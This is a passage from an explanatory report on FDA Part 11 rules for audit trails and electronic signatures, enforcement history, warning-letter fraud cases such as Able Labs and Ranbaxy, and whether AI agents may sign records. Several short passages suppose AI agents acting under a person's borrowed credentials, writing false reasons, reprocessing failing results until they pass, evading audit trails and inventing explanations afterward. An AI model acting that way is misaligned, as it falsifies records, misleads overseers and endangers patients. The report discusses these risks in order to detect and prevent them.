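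Suppose also that the label really says 10. The agent never saw it and inferred 11 from the press records, so the firm starts its investigation with the tablets from 10:30 instead of those from 10:15. When asked, Novak says she never touched the number. The trail contradicts her, and the password controls also count against her because they exist to make such denials hard to believe. The recorded reason, "Misread label", is false too. It is a claim about what Novak did, which the agent had no way of knowing.

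The closest case to this in FDA's guidance is the shared login. FDA objects to people changing data through one because it doesn't identify a unique individual. But a reader who sees an account called "lab1" can at least guess that several people may have used it, and would have no reason to suspect this from Novak's name. Paper records have a better convention for acting on someone's behalf. In 1997 FDA told commenters that a delegate should sign in his or her own name, as "X for Y", and not in the name of the person who delegated. When an agent uses borrowed credentials, the trail records its actions under the delegator's name. To discover that an agent had made the changes, the firm would need evidence from outside the trail, such as a door record showing that Novak was at lunch, or it might notice a run of changes faster than anyone can type.

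Under a standing authorisation, the name in the log depends on how the agent logs in. If it has its own account, the log correctly shows that release-agent-01 released the batch. If it uses the head of quality's login, the log shows her releasing a batch she never looked at. An authority check would allow the release in both cases if the firm had given the account permission to release batches, because the check doesn't test whether anyone has considered this particular batch. The authorisation is in a separate document, which the head of quality may have signed months earlier. The reason field is the obvious place to cite that document, but Part 11 doesn't require the firm to include one.

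## How firms put the rule into practice

When Part 11 took effect in August 1997, drug firms had to bring the laboratory databases and production software they already owned up to the same standard as anything they bought later. In about 2000, Martin, an analyst at AMR Research, wrote in *Part 11 Moves the Focus of Regulatory Compliance Beyond the Manufacturing Operation* that many of these systems were home-made or so old that their vendors no longer supported them. He also gave an estimate that as much as 95% of the industry's record-keeping and trial data management still ran on paper.

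### The first remediation programmes

Firms did little about Part 11 at first, according to Medical Device Network, because they were busy preparing their computers for the date change at the start of 2000 ("Y2K"). In 1999, the drug companies' trade association, PhRMA, sent FDA a paper setting out its concerns. FDA didn't want to hold separate talks with each industry, so it asked PhRMA to form a coalition, which first met in the summer of 2000. By the time Martin wrote, FDA had begun sending warning letters over Part 11.

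Martin compared the work ahead on Part 11 with Y2K, when firms had to find and correct every date field before a known deadline and could buy tools that did this automatically. Part 11 work had no deadline except the next inspection, and firms first had to work out which systems held required records and what each system lacked.

Pharma Manufacturing's *The Paperless Chase* (2003) describes how Solvay Pharmaceuticals set out to comply with the rule. Solvay wrote a master plan, trained its staff and began listing its old systems. It then planned to draw up and carry out corrections for each system. It gave priority to departments that generate raw data, such as manufacturing and quality control, and left out legal and human resources. In March 2003, six years after FDA issued the rule, Solvay was two or three months behind with its list. It didn't expect to comply fully before 2010, but believed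 it was ahead of most firms.

A firm that couldn't replace an old system could add a "wrapper", separate software that handled security, identity and the audit trail for it. This was cheaper than a new system, but the wrapper's audit trail would presumably miss any change someone made directly in the old system.

### What the programmes cost

Manufacturers told AMR Research that they expected to spend $100 million to $250 million each on Part 11 compliance, and some thought it would cost them more than Y2K had. A decade later, Pharma Manufacturing's *21 CFR Part 11 Compliance Roadmap* (2013) cited "some analysts" who put the cost at $5 million to $400 million, depending on a company's size and the state of its systems.

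These figures are forecasts and estimates, and nobody seems to have checked them against what firms spent. Many of the people quoted at the time sold software or consulting. Martin reported that executives suspected consultants and vendors of exaggerating the problem to raise revenue, as they believed had happened with Y2K. A large company could plausibly have spent tens of millions of dollars, but the higher figures warrant more caution.

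Some of this spending would have been necessary without Part 11. Pharmaceutical Technology Europe's *The End of the 21 CFR Part 11 Controversy and Confusion?* (2003) argued that FDA had "grossly underestimated" the cost because it assumed that drug firms already developed and tested software competently, which most did not. These firms routinely validated their production processes but treated software validation as an extra imposed by regulators, although the predicate rules already required it. A firm that had neglected this for years had to catch up, and probably counted the expense as a cost of Part 11.

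### The complaint that the rule blocked new technology

FDA had said it wanted the rule to permit the widest possible use of electronic technology. Industry complained that the rule instead restricted that use and discouraged innovation without much benefit to public health.

Pharma Manufacturing gave the example of a computer that sends updated forms to a client's site several thousand times a day. Some people read Part 11 as forbidding automated login scripts, so a person would have to log on for each update, which is impossible. One suggested workaround was to send the data from a secure room where workers signed in at the door. Forbidding scripts was a very strict reading, since the rule's text doesn't mention them and sending a form isn't the same as signing it. But a firm that feared an inspection might well have adopted that reading.

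FDA contributed to this caution. Its officials gave opinions at conferences, which people in the industry called "podium policy", and according to Pharmaceutical Technology Europe these interpretations grew broader over time. One draft guidance suggested that firms should convert original records into formats that suited FDA's computers. An Oracle executive told Pharma Manufacturing that firms preferred to wait and watch a competitor go first, because the first company with a fully working Part 11 system would probably get an FDA audit.

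Banks had relied on electronic transactions for decades, and one consultant pointed out that a cash-machine PIN does much the same job as the FDA's electronic signature. Pharmaceutical Technology Europe disagreed with firms that saw the audit trail as a convenience for inspectors. When a batch fails, the firm needs the trail to find out why, or it can't be sure the next batch won't fail in the same way.

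### What FDA stopped enforcing in 2003

In February 2003 FDA withdrew its draft guidance documents on Part 11, along with its policy guide on enforcement, and published a new draft. In the final version, published that August, FDA said it was re-examining Part 11 and expected to revise it. Until then, it would interpret the rule narrowly and exercise "enforcement discretion", meaning it would not act against firms for breaking certain provisions, though these remained law.

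| Subject | What FDA said it would not enforce | What still binds the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Part 11's requirement to validate systems | Any predicate rule that requires validation, such as the one for devices |
| Audit trail | Part 11's requirement for a computer-generated, time-stamped trail | Predicate rules on dates, times, the order of events and preserving earlier entries |
| Copies | Part 11's requirements for producing copies of records | FDA's right under the predicate rules to inspect all records |
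| Retention | Part 11's requirement to protect records so that they stay easy to retrieve | The retention periods in the predicate rules |
| Systems in use before 20 August 1997 | All of Part 11, under certain conditions | All predicate rules |

An older system qualified if it had met the predicate rules before that date, still met them, and had documents showing that it was fit for its purpose. Pharmaceutical Technology Europe doubted that many systems could pass, because few had fully complied in 1997. It also asked what would happen to systems that firms had changed since then, which included most of them. Under FDA's final version, Part 11 controls should apply to a changed system if the changes would stop it from meeting the predicate rules.

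FDA said it would keep enforcing the rest of Part 11, including access limits and other preventive checks, staff training, written policies on accountability for signatures, and all the main provisions on electronic signatures. The five subjects in the table are also the ones FDA listed as the main sources of complaint, so it may have chosen them because firms objected to them most, not because it thought they mattered least. FDA would still use Part 11 to insist that a signature belonged to one person, but it would rely on the predicate rules to find out who had changed the record before that person signed it.

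### Signed printouts

In its 2003 guidance, FDA also accepted hybrid systems, which combine paper and electronic records or signatures. In a common hybrid system, a firm keeps a record on a computer but prints it out for someone to sign by hand. FDA let firms archive electronic records on paper or microfilm and delete the originals, as long as the copies preserved the content and meaning and the firm met the predicate rules.

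Whether Part 11 applies to a printed record depends on whether people use the paper or the electronic version. If an analyst prints tablet test results and the quality unit works from the signed page, FDA would generally regard the record as paper. If the reviewers look at the results on screen and leave the printout in a folder, FDA may decide that the electronic version is the real record, regardless of the firm's procedures. FDA advised firms to decide in advance which version of each required record they would rely on, and to write the decision down.

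Pharmaceutical Technology Europe expected abuse of this rule. It argued that people with access to a computer system will use it even if the firm tells them to rely on the paper. A printout is also only as accurate as the system that produced it.

The weakness of a hybrid record for attribution is that the signature on paper isn't tied to the electronic data. The analyst's handwriting shows that she signed a page, but someone can change the result in the database the next day without touching the page. European and international inspectors proposed a remedy in a draft revision of their rules on computerised systems, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, released for consultation in 2025. (PIC/S is a scheme through which medicines inspectorates coordinate their standards.) The firm could print a hash of the electronic record on the page the analyst signs, which would expose any later change to the record.

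### The revision that never came

The Industry Coalition on Part 11 (2003), a group of drug and device makers, welcomed FDA's change of policy but urged the agency to explain it to its field inspectors. It also pointed out that FDA's guidance on computers in clinical trials still reflected the old approach. Under the new policy, firms could concentrate on systems where a fault was likely to matter. Contract Pharma described the work as finding and fixing vulnerable systems instead of overhauling every process.

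In September 2004 the coalition went further and petitioned FDA to revoke Part 11 completely, calling it "unnecessarily burdensome", according to The Tan Sheet's *CHPA, PhRMA Urge Part 11 Revocation In Citizen Petition* (2004). It argued that existing law and the predicate rules were enough to regulate electronic records and signatures, as The Pink Sheet Daily's *Part 11 Is "Unnecessarily Burdensome" And Should Be Revoked* reported. The argument was fair for audit trails, where FDA was already relying on the predicate rules, but weaker for signatures, because FDA's own working group had found no definition of "signature" in those rules.

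FDA neither revoked the rule nor carried out the revision it had announced. A consultant, Martin Browning, predicted that a new version would appear within months, make risk analysis compulsory and cost industry billions, according to FDAnews' *Mandatory Part 11 Risk Assessment Could Cost Industry Billions*, but no such rule appeared. FDA still listed the 2003 guidance as final in July 2026, so a policy meant to apply while FDA re-examined the rule has lasted 23 years.

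### The 2024 guidance on clinical trials

FDA issued new guidance for clinical trials in October 2024, after drafts in 2017 and 2023. The guidance replaced a version from May 2007 (FDA, 2024). It kept the narrow interpretation of Part 11 and applied it to technology that hardly existed in 2003, such as cloud services and wearable sensors.

When a company uses hospital records to support an application, FDA will check compliance with Part 11 from the point where the data enter the company's trial database. It does not intend to check the hospital's own record system. The company can name that system as the source, and FDA doesn't expect the company to identify the nurse or device that supplied each item.

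When a company running a trial uses a cloud service, it stays responsible for any duty it has not lawfully transferred to the supplier. It should have a written agreement with the supplier that sets out who does what, and FDA may also inspect the supplier. Under the guidance, firms should also keep a record of everyone with access to a trial system, including when each person joined and how their permissions have changed. Inspectors will check whether users have their own accounts and whether clinics report staff changes so that the company can cancel access.

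The guidance on audit trails is hard to follow. It says that trails "must" capture every change and the individual who made it, but then repeats that FDA does not intend to enforce this part of Part 11 and recommends that firms decide based on risk. A cautious firm will keep the trail, particularly since FDA notes that audit trails are standard in many electronic systems.

*FDA Finalizes Guidance on Use of Part 11 Electronic Systems*, by the law firm Cooley, pointed out that the guidance doesn't discuss AI, although companies had begun using it to authenticate signers, detect suspicious activity and clean trial data.

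### Testing software according to risk

FDA's other recent guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), applies only to medical devices. It covers computer software assurance, a way of deciding how much testing software needs before a firm uses it in production or quality management. FDA issued the final version on 24 September 2025 and replaced it with the current version on 3 February 2026, the day after a rewritten device quality rule took effect.

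The firm first identifies what each software function is for, then asks whether its failure could cause a quality problem that would foreseeably compromise safety. If so, FDA calls the function a "high process risk", and the firm may need detailed test scripts. For other functions, testers can explore the software without a script, and the firm may be able to rely partly or wholly on the vendor's testing. FDA also recommends keeping the software's own logs as evidence instead of screenshots.

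Two of FDA's examples differ only in whether a person checks the result. In the first, software orders materials and delivers them to the production line, and a qualified person checks them before use. FDA does not consider this a high process risk. In the second, the software also does the checking, which makes the process risk high. The guidance covers bots and AI tools, so a device maker would presumably have to test an agent that accepts materials by itself more rigorously than one whose choices a person checks.

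FDA's example puts an electronic signature function in the lower-risk category because its failure might cause the firm to break the rules but would not foreseeably hurt anyone. The firm in the example therefore assesses the vendor and has users test the function in realistic scenarios. This approach makes sense for protecting patients, but it also means that a firm can test the function that ties its records to people fairly lightly.

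FDA's 2003 promise not to enforce Part 11's validation requirement does not extend to the separate validation requirement in the device rules. Craven reported in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* (2025) that FDA also did not take up requests to align the guidance more closely with similar documents.

### A compliant system today

A firm that sells medicines in both America and Europe has good reason to build one system that satisfies both sets of inspectors. The draft Annex 11 describes such a system more fully than any FDA document does, though it does not bind American firms as such.

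The head of quality logs in once in the morning, and the firm's other systems accept that login. This single sign-on lets her open and read the file on the tablet batch, but she has to identify herself again to sign the release. PIC/S would require this second check to be at least as strong as the original login, and would not accept the earlier login, or a smart card or PIN alone, in its place. As under Part 11, a lighter check is enough for further signatures in immediate succession.

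Her permissions come from her role. She can release batches but can't alter test results, because the draft says that nobody should have more access than their job needs. She can't administer the system either. Only an administrator with no part in making or testing the product may switch off the audit trail, and the trail must record that it was switched off. Managers periodically review the list of accounts to confirm that each of their employees still needs their access. This is meant to catch cases such as an analyst who has moved to another department but can still edit results.

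The firm probably bought most of this software, and much of it may run on a supplier's computers, but under the draft the firm is still fully responsible. Depending on the risk, the firm should audit the supplier or assess it thoroughly. Their contract should cover help during inspections, the chance to test new versions before release, and a way for the firm to get its data back if the arrangement ends.

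FDA doesn't certify that products meet these standards, and it doesn't evaluate trial systems before firms use them. A firm that buys software advertised as "Part 11 compliant" therefore has only the vendor's word until it does its own checks. In 2003, Solvay's head of quality found that some equipment sold as compliant was only partly compliant. The same year, a software executive told Pharma Manufacturing that nearly every company in his field claimed full compliance out of the box, and that they were "all lying" because each drug firm needed a system fitted to its own processes.

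Australia's medicines regulator, TGA (2025), told an audience that firms could apply the current principles of Annex 11 even to newer technology such as cloud services and machine learning, but "often aren't" doing so. Its inspectors found problems at every stage, from choosing a system to maintaining it and controlling its use. This impression carries some weight because it comes from inspectors, but it doesn't show how many firms comply.

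### Software that acted before AI

Software acted on required records long before AI agents existed. For example, a laboratory balance may send each weight straight to a database, and a scheduled job may copy the day's results to another system at midnight. Such programs often need their own logins, known as service accounts.

The draft Annex 11 mostly treats such software as equipment. Under the draft, a validated interface between an instrument and a database is preferable to copying the figures by hand, because people make copying errors. But the section on access requires "unique and personal accounts" for users, and the section on audit trails requires a log of "all manual user interactions". Neither section mentions service accounts, and the sections on data handling and signatures don't either.

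This leaves open who owns a service account. An employee's manager confirms that the employee still needs access, but an account that runs a scheduled overnight job has no manager to do this. The draft lists a "process owner" and a "system owner" among the people who should work together on a system. A firm could make either of them responsible for the account, but it would have to do so in its own procedures. If it doesn't, the account may stay active after everyone who knew its purpose has left.

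In practice, firms relied largely on the validation file to show who was responsible for such a program. In its guidance on software assurance, FDA asks for a record of who tested the software and when, and in the higher-risk examples also for the signature of someone with authority to approve the result. If the midnight job put tablet weights in the wrong column, the log would show only the service account, but the firm could look up who had tested and approved the job. This was a reasonable substitute for a name on each entry because the job did the same thing every night, so whoever approved it had, in effect, approved its entries in advance. Approving an agent that chose different steps for each batch would not cover its entries in this way.

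Even with ordinary software, the value of the approval depended on the testing behind it. Pharmaceutical Technology Europe described a company that had written its own laboratory system nearly 20 years earlier and trusted it completely. When FDA questioned whether the company had validated the system, the company defended it, then looked more closely and found that the software had been designed to round numbers incorrectly. This put many years of quality control results in doubt. A log of which analyst had run each test would not have exposed the fault, because the software made the same rounding error for every analyst.

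## What warning letters show about failed attribution

Many of FDA's warning letters to drug firms cite failures to establish who did the work. Several people shared one login, the firm couldn't say who had deleted a result, or a supervisor signed for work on a day when he was somewhere else. The cases below show which attribution failures FDA punishes and how it finds them. None of them involves an AI agent, though in April 2026 FDA wrote to one firm, Purolea, about its use of AI.

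### Why the letters seldom cite Part 11

A search of warning letters for Part 11 citations will miss most of these cases, because FDA usually cites the predicate rules instead. It has not enforced Part 11's audit trail requirement since 2003, and a breach of the manufacturing rules in Part 211 is enough to make a drug adulterated.

In these cases, FDA most often cites 211.68(b), which requires controls over computer systems so that only authorised personnel can change production records "or other records". It also cites 211.194(a), which requires laboratory records to contain complete data from every test, and 211.188(b)(11), which requires batch records to identify the people involved in each significant step. *FDA Warning Letter on Data Integrity Issues*, a summary of FDA's June 2024 letter to the Dominican firm Laboratorio Magnachem International, notes that FDA always refers to Part 211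 in such letters, even when the complaint is about data integrity (whether records are complete, consistent and accurate).

Counting citations of 211.68(b) doesn't solve the problem either, because FDA may treat an unread audit trail as a failure of the quality unit and a false signature as a fault in the batch record. An FDA official similarly said that FDA cites data integrity in warning letters for different reasons, and called it the biggest issue that investigators find (Craven, *Data integrity is 'biggest issue' for drug, API firms during inspections*, 2024).

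### Shared logins

In May 2011, inspectors found that all employees of Biochem Laboratories, a contract testing laboratory in New Jersey, used the same username and password (Taylor, *FDA hits lab with warning letter for using one login for all staff*, 2012). Biochem had also not documented changes to its software or to the data on its instruments. In a warning letter dated February 2012 (Gaffney, *FDA To Contract Laboratory*, 2012), FDA told Biochem that the integrity of its data was therefore not assured. The companies whose products Biochem tested also lacked that assurance.

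Ofni Systems quotes an older letter about a laboratory where managers logged in with a shared password and analysts then worked in the managers' sessions. Any analyst or manager could change any test method or record, and nobody had to review the audit trail. FDA cited 211.68(b). This letter is the closest precedent for an agent that uses someone else's credentials, such as the one in Novak's session, and FDA could cite the same rule.

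A login can also remain in use after its owner leaves. In another letter that Ofni Systems quotes, records from March and July 2021 carried the name of someone who had left the company in September 2019. Employees there also shared logins to record that they had completed manufacturing steps. FDA called this unacceptable because it prevents anyone from identifying the individuals who used the system.

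Landy International, a maker of hand sanitiser in Xiamen, China, kept the shared password for its gas chromatography software in an unsecured drawer. The software had no audit trail, and in December 2023 inspectors found numerous analysis reports and test methods in the computer's recycling bin. FDA cited 211.68(b) in *Warning Letter 320-24-43* (2024) and rejected Landy's promise to train its staff and upgrade the software, because Landy had not explained who would have access to what, or how it would protect its data in the meantime.

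FDA asked Landy to investigate the extent of the inaccurate records, assess the risk to patients and plan how to correct its systems. The investigation was to include interviews with current and former employees. When several people share a login, asking them may be the only way to find out who did what. FDA had already placed Landy on import alert in May 2024, but probably not because of the shared password alone. The firm had also failed to test its sanitiser adequately for strength, or its ethanol for methanol, which is poisonous.

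### Administrator rights and deleted tests

When FDA inspected Ava Inc., a drug maker in Willowbrook, Illinois, in October 2025, staff shared a login for the instruments that tested drugs for impurities. Analysts had administrator rights, so they could alter and delete their own data. Investigators found deleted test sequences in the recycle bin, some from stability studies, which show how long a drug lasts.

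Ava's analysts also made "trial injections", running a sample through the instrument before the official test, supposedly to check that the instrument was ready. But they used samples of the product. One trial injection gave a result outside the limits. The analyst made a second one, then ran the test again from another position in the instrument and reported the result that passed. Ava neither reported nor investigated the failure.

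An audit trail entry that named the analyst for the passing result would have been accurate, because the analyst did run that test, but it would not have shown a reviewer how many tests came before that one.

In its reply, Ava blamed the operator for violating company procedure by not recording the trial injection. But Ava's written procedure for gas chromatography required staff to run a trial injection and leave it out of the raw data. FDA found this particularly concerning because the procedure in effect directed staff to break the rules. An AI agent following the procedure would also have left out failing results.

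In FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-64* (2026), dated 14 April, the agency cited 211.68(b) for the logins and deletions, 211.194(a) for the incomplete records and 211.22(a) for the quality unit, which had no written procedure for reviewing audit trails. It asked Ava to:

- list every laboratory system and what each type of user can do in it, naming everyone with administrator rights;
- explain how it will keep those rights away from people who do the testing;
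- have an independent reviewer examine all trial injections from the last five years;
- report whether the individuals responsible for the lapses can still influence its data.

Two other letters show how much an audit trail matters once someone has deleted a test. At one plant, inspectors saw from the audit trails of two instruments that operators had deleted at least six tests. The firm then searched further and found 25, according to Ofni Systems. At another plant, analysts saved injections in a folder called "Test" that had no audit trail, then deleted some. According to the letter, which Ofni Systems quotes, that firm couldn't tell FDA what the injections were, who had made them or when they were deleted.

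### Audit trails that nobody switched on or read

Shriram Institute for Industrial Research, a contract laboratory in Delhi, switched on the audit trails of its chromatography instruments just before an FDA inspection in October 2019, according to *FDA warns Indian testing firm, two device makers and a university lab* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. An inspector who checked only whether the trails were running would have seen nothing wrong. FDA had already cited Shriram over its audit trails in 2016.

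An audit trail can go unreviewed. *Data Integrity Problems as Main Topic of an FDA Warning Letter* describes a laboratory whose managers did not review the audit trail of their chromatography software before releasing a batch. FDA had found the same fault there in 2017. All the laboratory's staff also shared an account that could change and delete files.

### Able Laboratories

Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in Cranbury, New Jersey, is the best example of an unread trail. Its chromatography system kept the failing results, but its quality unit released batches without reviewing either the electronic data or the audit trails. FDA (2005) set out what had happened in a Form 483 after an inspection that lasted from 2 May to 1 July. The form includes these results, as percentages of the intended amount of drug or, for atenolol, of the amount that dissolved in the test:

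| Product and test | Original result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Atenolol tablet, amount dissolved (at least 85% required) | 30.9% | 102.8% |
| Nitroglycerin tablets, strength | 75.8% | 101.5% |
| Diphenoxylate and atropine tablets, strength after 21 months (80–120% allowed) | 78.4% | 90.4% |
| Propoxyphene and acetaminophen, evenness of the powder blend | 238.5% | 103.2% |

When a sample failed, analysts and supervisors tested it again or recalculated the result until it passed. They swapped vials, changed the settings used to convert a chromatogram into a number, and altered the recorded weight of the sample. In one test of propoxyphene tablets, an analyst changed the weights until the result rose from 89.9% to 95.9%. Entering a weight about 6% too low would have been enough, because the calculation normally divides the amount of drug found by the weight of the sample (89.9 ÷ 95.9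 ≈ 0.94).

Someone then cut and pasted the headings on printed chromatograms so that a reviewer would see an unbroken sequence of injections. This worked because reviewers relied on the paper file while the original results stayed in the computer.

FDA relied on the reported results too. In March 2004, Able asked for permission to stop testing whether the propoxyphene powder was evenly mixed. It supported the request with passing results only, although one of the batches it used as support had also produced the 238.5% result. FDA agreed to the request that September.

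By August 2007, six quality control employees had pleaded guilty to conspiracy. They described a "secret project, directed by the highest levels of the company", according to Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007). Requiring a second person to review laboratory data gave little protection when supervisors were replacing results themselves.

Accounts differ on who discovered the fraud. The US Securities and Exchange Commission said that Able discovered the faulty testing in May 2005, while Pink Sheet's *Able Labs To Withdraw Seven ANDAs; Data Integrity Concerns Cited* credited FDA's inspection. In either case, the proof was in Able's files, and it may have been there for years. Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA debars four QC officials over Able Labs recall scandal* (2012) reports that FDA accused one former supervisor of manipulating stability data in December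 2001.

Able stopped production and recalled all 3,184 batches of its products, and its share price fell 75% in one day. It proposed to revalidate its old data under new management and have an independent consultant verify them. Pink Sheet's *FDA Rejects Able Labs' Plan To Return Products To Market* reported that FDA refused and wanted new applications with new data. That would have taken up to 18 months, longer than Able could survive. It filed for bankruptcy in July and had sold its assets to Sun Pharmaceutical Industries by the end of the year.

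### Signatures by people who were elsewhere

Ranbaxy Laboratories, then India's largest drug maker, had a unit at Batamandi in Paonta Sahib. In March 2008, FDA's investigators compared the unit's records with the security guards' handwritten gate log. They found 14 cleaning records in which the person who signed as having checked the equipment had not been there that day. In four batch records, a supervisor had initialled manufacturing steps on days when he was absent. In another three, the people recorded as doing the work had left before it took place.

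Ranbaxy replied that nobody had intended the gate log to be accurate. In the same paragraph, the company relied on the log to show that one of the employees had been present on other days. It said that the supervisor had believed he didn't need to be present to sign as having checked something, so he had a colleague bring the records to him at the main plant.

In its warning letter to Ranbaxy of 16 September 2008, FDA cited 211.182 for the cleaning records, 211.188(b)(11) for the batch records and 211.192 for the quality unit's review. FDA said that independent verification exists because work involving human judgement is open to human error, and that reading the cleaning log afterwards doesn't count as verification. It asked Ranbaxy to explain how supervisors verify cleaning, to investigate whether similar cases existed, and to say why its quality unit had not noticed these problems.

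The people named in these signatures did sign, so every Part 11 control on signer identity could have worked perfectly. The supervisor didn't deny signing, but his signature was false because he hadn't done what he signed for, and only a record of where he had been could show that.

### Ranbaxy from the first report to the guilty plea

By then Ranbaxy had been in trouble with FDA for over two years. Eban (2013) reconstructed the case in *Dirty medicine* from interviews and more than 1,000 confidential company documents. In August 2004, the company's head of research asked an engineer, Dinesh Thakur, to compare its data with what it had told regulators. Later that year, the head of research told a committee of the board that the company had used partly fabricated data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested eight of the 163 products it had approval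 to sell in Brazil.

Ranbaxy presented good results from one market as results for the drugs sold in another. According to former employees, it also sometimes tested a competitor's brand-name drug in place of its own copy. Staff backdated documents, and Thakur's team heard that officials had forged a procedure and left it overnight in a "steam room" to make it look old.

Ranbaxy's stability tests are the clearest example of false dates. To find out how long a drug lasts, a firm stores samples under set conditions and tests them at intervals, such as after three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy often ran all these tests on the same day or within a few days, then reported them as if it had kept to the schedule. It also stored samples in refrigerators, where drugs generally break down more slowly, and did not tell FDA.

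In a February 2009 letter, FDA listed the findings of Ranbaxy's own audit. The auditors found wrong test dates in all 171 test reports they examined on samples stored in refrigerators. Ranbaxy then sent FDA two sets of corrected reports for some batches of a cholesterol drug, and the two sets conflicted in places. Both showed that three people had prepared, checked and approved them.

FDA discovered this with Thakur's help. Its inspectors had passed Paonta Sahib in December 2004. Thakur resigned the following April and wrote to regulators in August 2005. FDA ordered new inspections that October but, as was normal for foreign inspections, gave the company almost three months' notice. Thakur warned that senior managers were at the plants producing documents for the inspectors to find. Even so, the inspectors knew where to look when they arrived in February 2006. They found that staff routinely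 discarded raw data, and that test chambers were full of samples with no logbook to identify them.

Someone with access to a company's servers could also alter a log so that it points to an innocent employee. Shortly before Thakur resigned, Ranbaxy accused him of looking at pornography on his office computer. He told Eban that his network administrator had found evidence that the corporate IT department had entered his division's servers and attached his computer's address to several searches. No court has tested his account.

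FDA sent Ranbaxy a warning letter in June 2006 and two more in September 2008, when it also stopped imports of 30 drugs from two plants. In 2009 the agency suspended its normal review of applications containing data from the Paonta Sahib plant. A court-enforced agreement in 2012 barred Ranbaxy from selling drugs in America that were made at several Indian plants until the company could verify their quality.

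In May 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. It admitted making and distributing adulterated drugs, failing to file required reports and making material false statements to FDA (Florence, Luce and colleagues, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, 2013). The $500 million settlement consisted of a $150 million criminal fine and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims (HHS OIG, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013).

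How much this hurt Ranbaxy is debatable. FDA had let it keep its exclusive right to launch the first generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, and that product brought in $600 million in six months. But FDA barred drugs from two more Ranbaxy plants, in September 2013 and January 2014, and Sun Pharma announced later in 2014 that it was buying the company, according to FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*. Sun had also bought what was left of Able.

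Some of Eban's account depends on former employees, and Thakur received more than $48 million as a whistleblower. One former official disputes part of what he said. The guilty plea is also narrower than the article, covering certain drugs from two plants rather than 40 countries. But the company's admissions and FDA's letters confirm the central claims about false data.

### How common these failures are

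*Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters* (Hartmann and Oestreich, 2026) counted 303 FDA warning letters about drugs and biological products in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 190 the year before. More than half did not follow an inspection. Most of those came from reviews of websites, labels or advertising, often for weight-loss drugs, and have little to do with factory records. Letters that followed an inspection are a better guide to problems with those records, and they rose from 74 in 2022 to 94 in 2023, 111 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

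*What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance* (Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu, 2025) reviews 85 letters to makers of drug products and reports data integrity concerns in 15% of them. The share was 60% for Indian sites, 21% for Chinese sites and 10% for American sites. But 15% of 85 is only about 13 letters, so the Indian figure must be based on just a few.

Older figures are much higher. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, cites analyses that found data integrity language in about 80% of letters on drug manufacturing in 2016 and 57% in 2018. These analyses may not have counted the same things, so the figures don't prove that record-keeping has improved. The percentage also depends on which firms receive letters. Of the 135 inspection-based letters in 2025, 61 went to makers of non-prescription products such as hand sanitisers and sunscreens. Some of these firms, like Landy,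 had not done basic tests, so they had no results from those tests to falsify.

These numbers don't measure how many firms have the problem. According to FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*, the agency carried out 1,248 drug quality inspections in the 2025 fiscal year and has 5,953 manufacturing sites in its catalogue, so it inspected at most about a fifth of them. It also chooses sites according to risk, not at random. A rise in letters may only reflect more inspections, which is the explanation RAPS reported FDA gave when letters to human drug sites reached a five-year high in 2024.

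The figures exclude undetected falsification. A survey of inspection results in December 2004 would have counted Paonta Sahib among the good plants. Foreign firms have also had more time than American ones to prepare for inspections, although in 2025 FDA expanded unannounced inspections abroad and said it would end the "double standard" (Pharma Manufacturing, 2025).

### What exposed the failures, and what would expose an agent

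| Case | What exposed it | Would this work if an agent had done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Able | Failing results still in the electronic files | Yes, if the agent can't delete them and someone looks |
| Ranbaxy, 2006 | An informant told FDA where to look | Only if a person knew what the agent was doing |
| Ranbaxy, 2008 | The gate log showed that signers were absent | Yes for an agent using an absent person's login, but not for one with its own account |
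| Landy and Ava, deleted files | Inspectors looked in the recycling bin | Not if the agent's deletions bypass the bin |
| Ava, missing week | A usage log listed tests that were not in the audit trail | Only if the agent doesn't write both records |

At Ava, the audit trail of an infrared instrument showed no activity for eight days at the end of September 2025, but the daily usage log showed that staff had tested drugs with it on those days. An analyst said that the system often crashed. Either the audit trail had lost the entries or the log recorded tests that nobody had run. An inspector who had seen only one of the two records would have had no reason to question it.

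The gate log at Batamandi worked similarly. The guards had no part in making drugs, and the supervisors probably never thought of the log as evidence about a batch. A firm that uses agents could keep a comparable record outside the agent's reach, such as a log of network traffic that a different department controls. This record would be of little use if the agent had the administrator rights that Ava gave its analysts.

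Informants are harder to replace. Falsifying results at Able took several chemists and supervisors, and according to Thakur, senior managers at Ranbaxy commonly knew about the falsification there. Any of them could have reported it, and one eventually did. A manager who told an AI agent to reprocess failing results until they passed might need no other help. FDA's argument that an accomplice might expose a cheat doesn't apply if the accomplice is software that nobody has set up to report anything.

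An agent could also leave better evidence than a chemist does. If the firm keeps the agent's instructions and a full record of its steps, an inspector could read the order to repeat the test and see every result that followed. At Able, investigators had to piece this together from data files and later from guilty pleas. Without such a record, interviews like those FDA demanded from Landy and Ava would be of limited use. The firm could ask the agent why it had changed a result, but the agent might make up its answer on the spot.

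## Whether an AI agent may sign or approve under FDA rules

FDA has published no ruling on whether an AI agent may sign a required record, so a firm has to work out the answer from Part 11, the replies to comments that FDA published with it in 1997, and the predicate rules. Together, these rule out an agent's signature fairly clearly. An agent may still do a good deal of work that needs no signature, but that work does not include approvals, because FDA treats an approval as a kind of signing.

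### Who counts as an individual

Under Part 11, only "an individual" can make an electronic signature. The 1994 proposal said "a person", but in FDA's main statute a "person" can also be a company or partnership. FDA therefore changed the word in the final rule to make clear that electronic signatures belong to "individual human beings". It also rejected a commenter's request to let signatures be assigned to organisations, and did not regard a corporate seal as an individual's signature. Humans can commit an organisation by signing for it, but a firm can't have its AI agent sign as the company.

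Two other FDA replies concern machines. One commenter asked whether the "persons" who may submit electronic records include devices, since computers often time-stamp records without human help. FDA answered that the term excludes devices and that adding a time stamp isn't signing. Another commenter wanted the definition of a closed system to mention communication between devices. FDA saw no need, because the rule was mainly about communication among humans.

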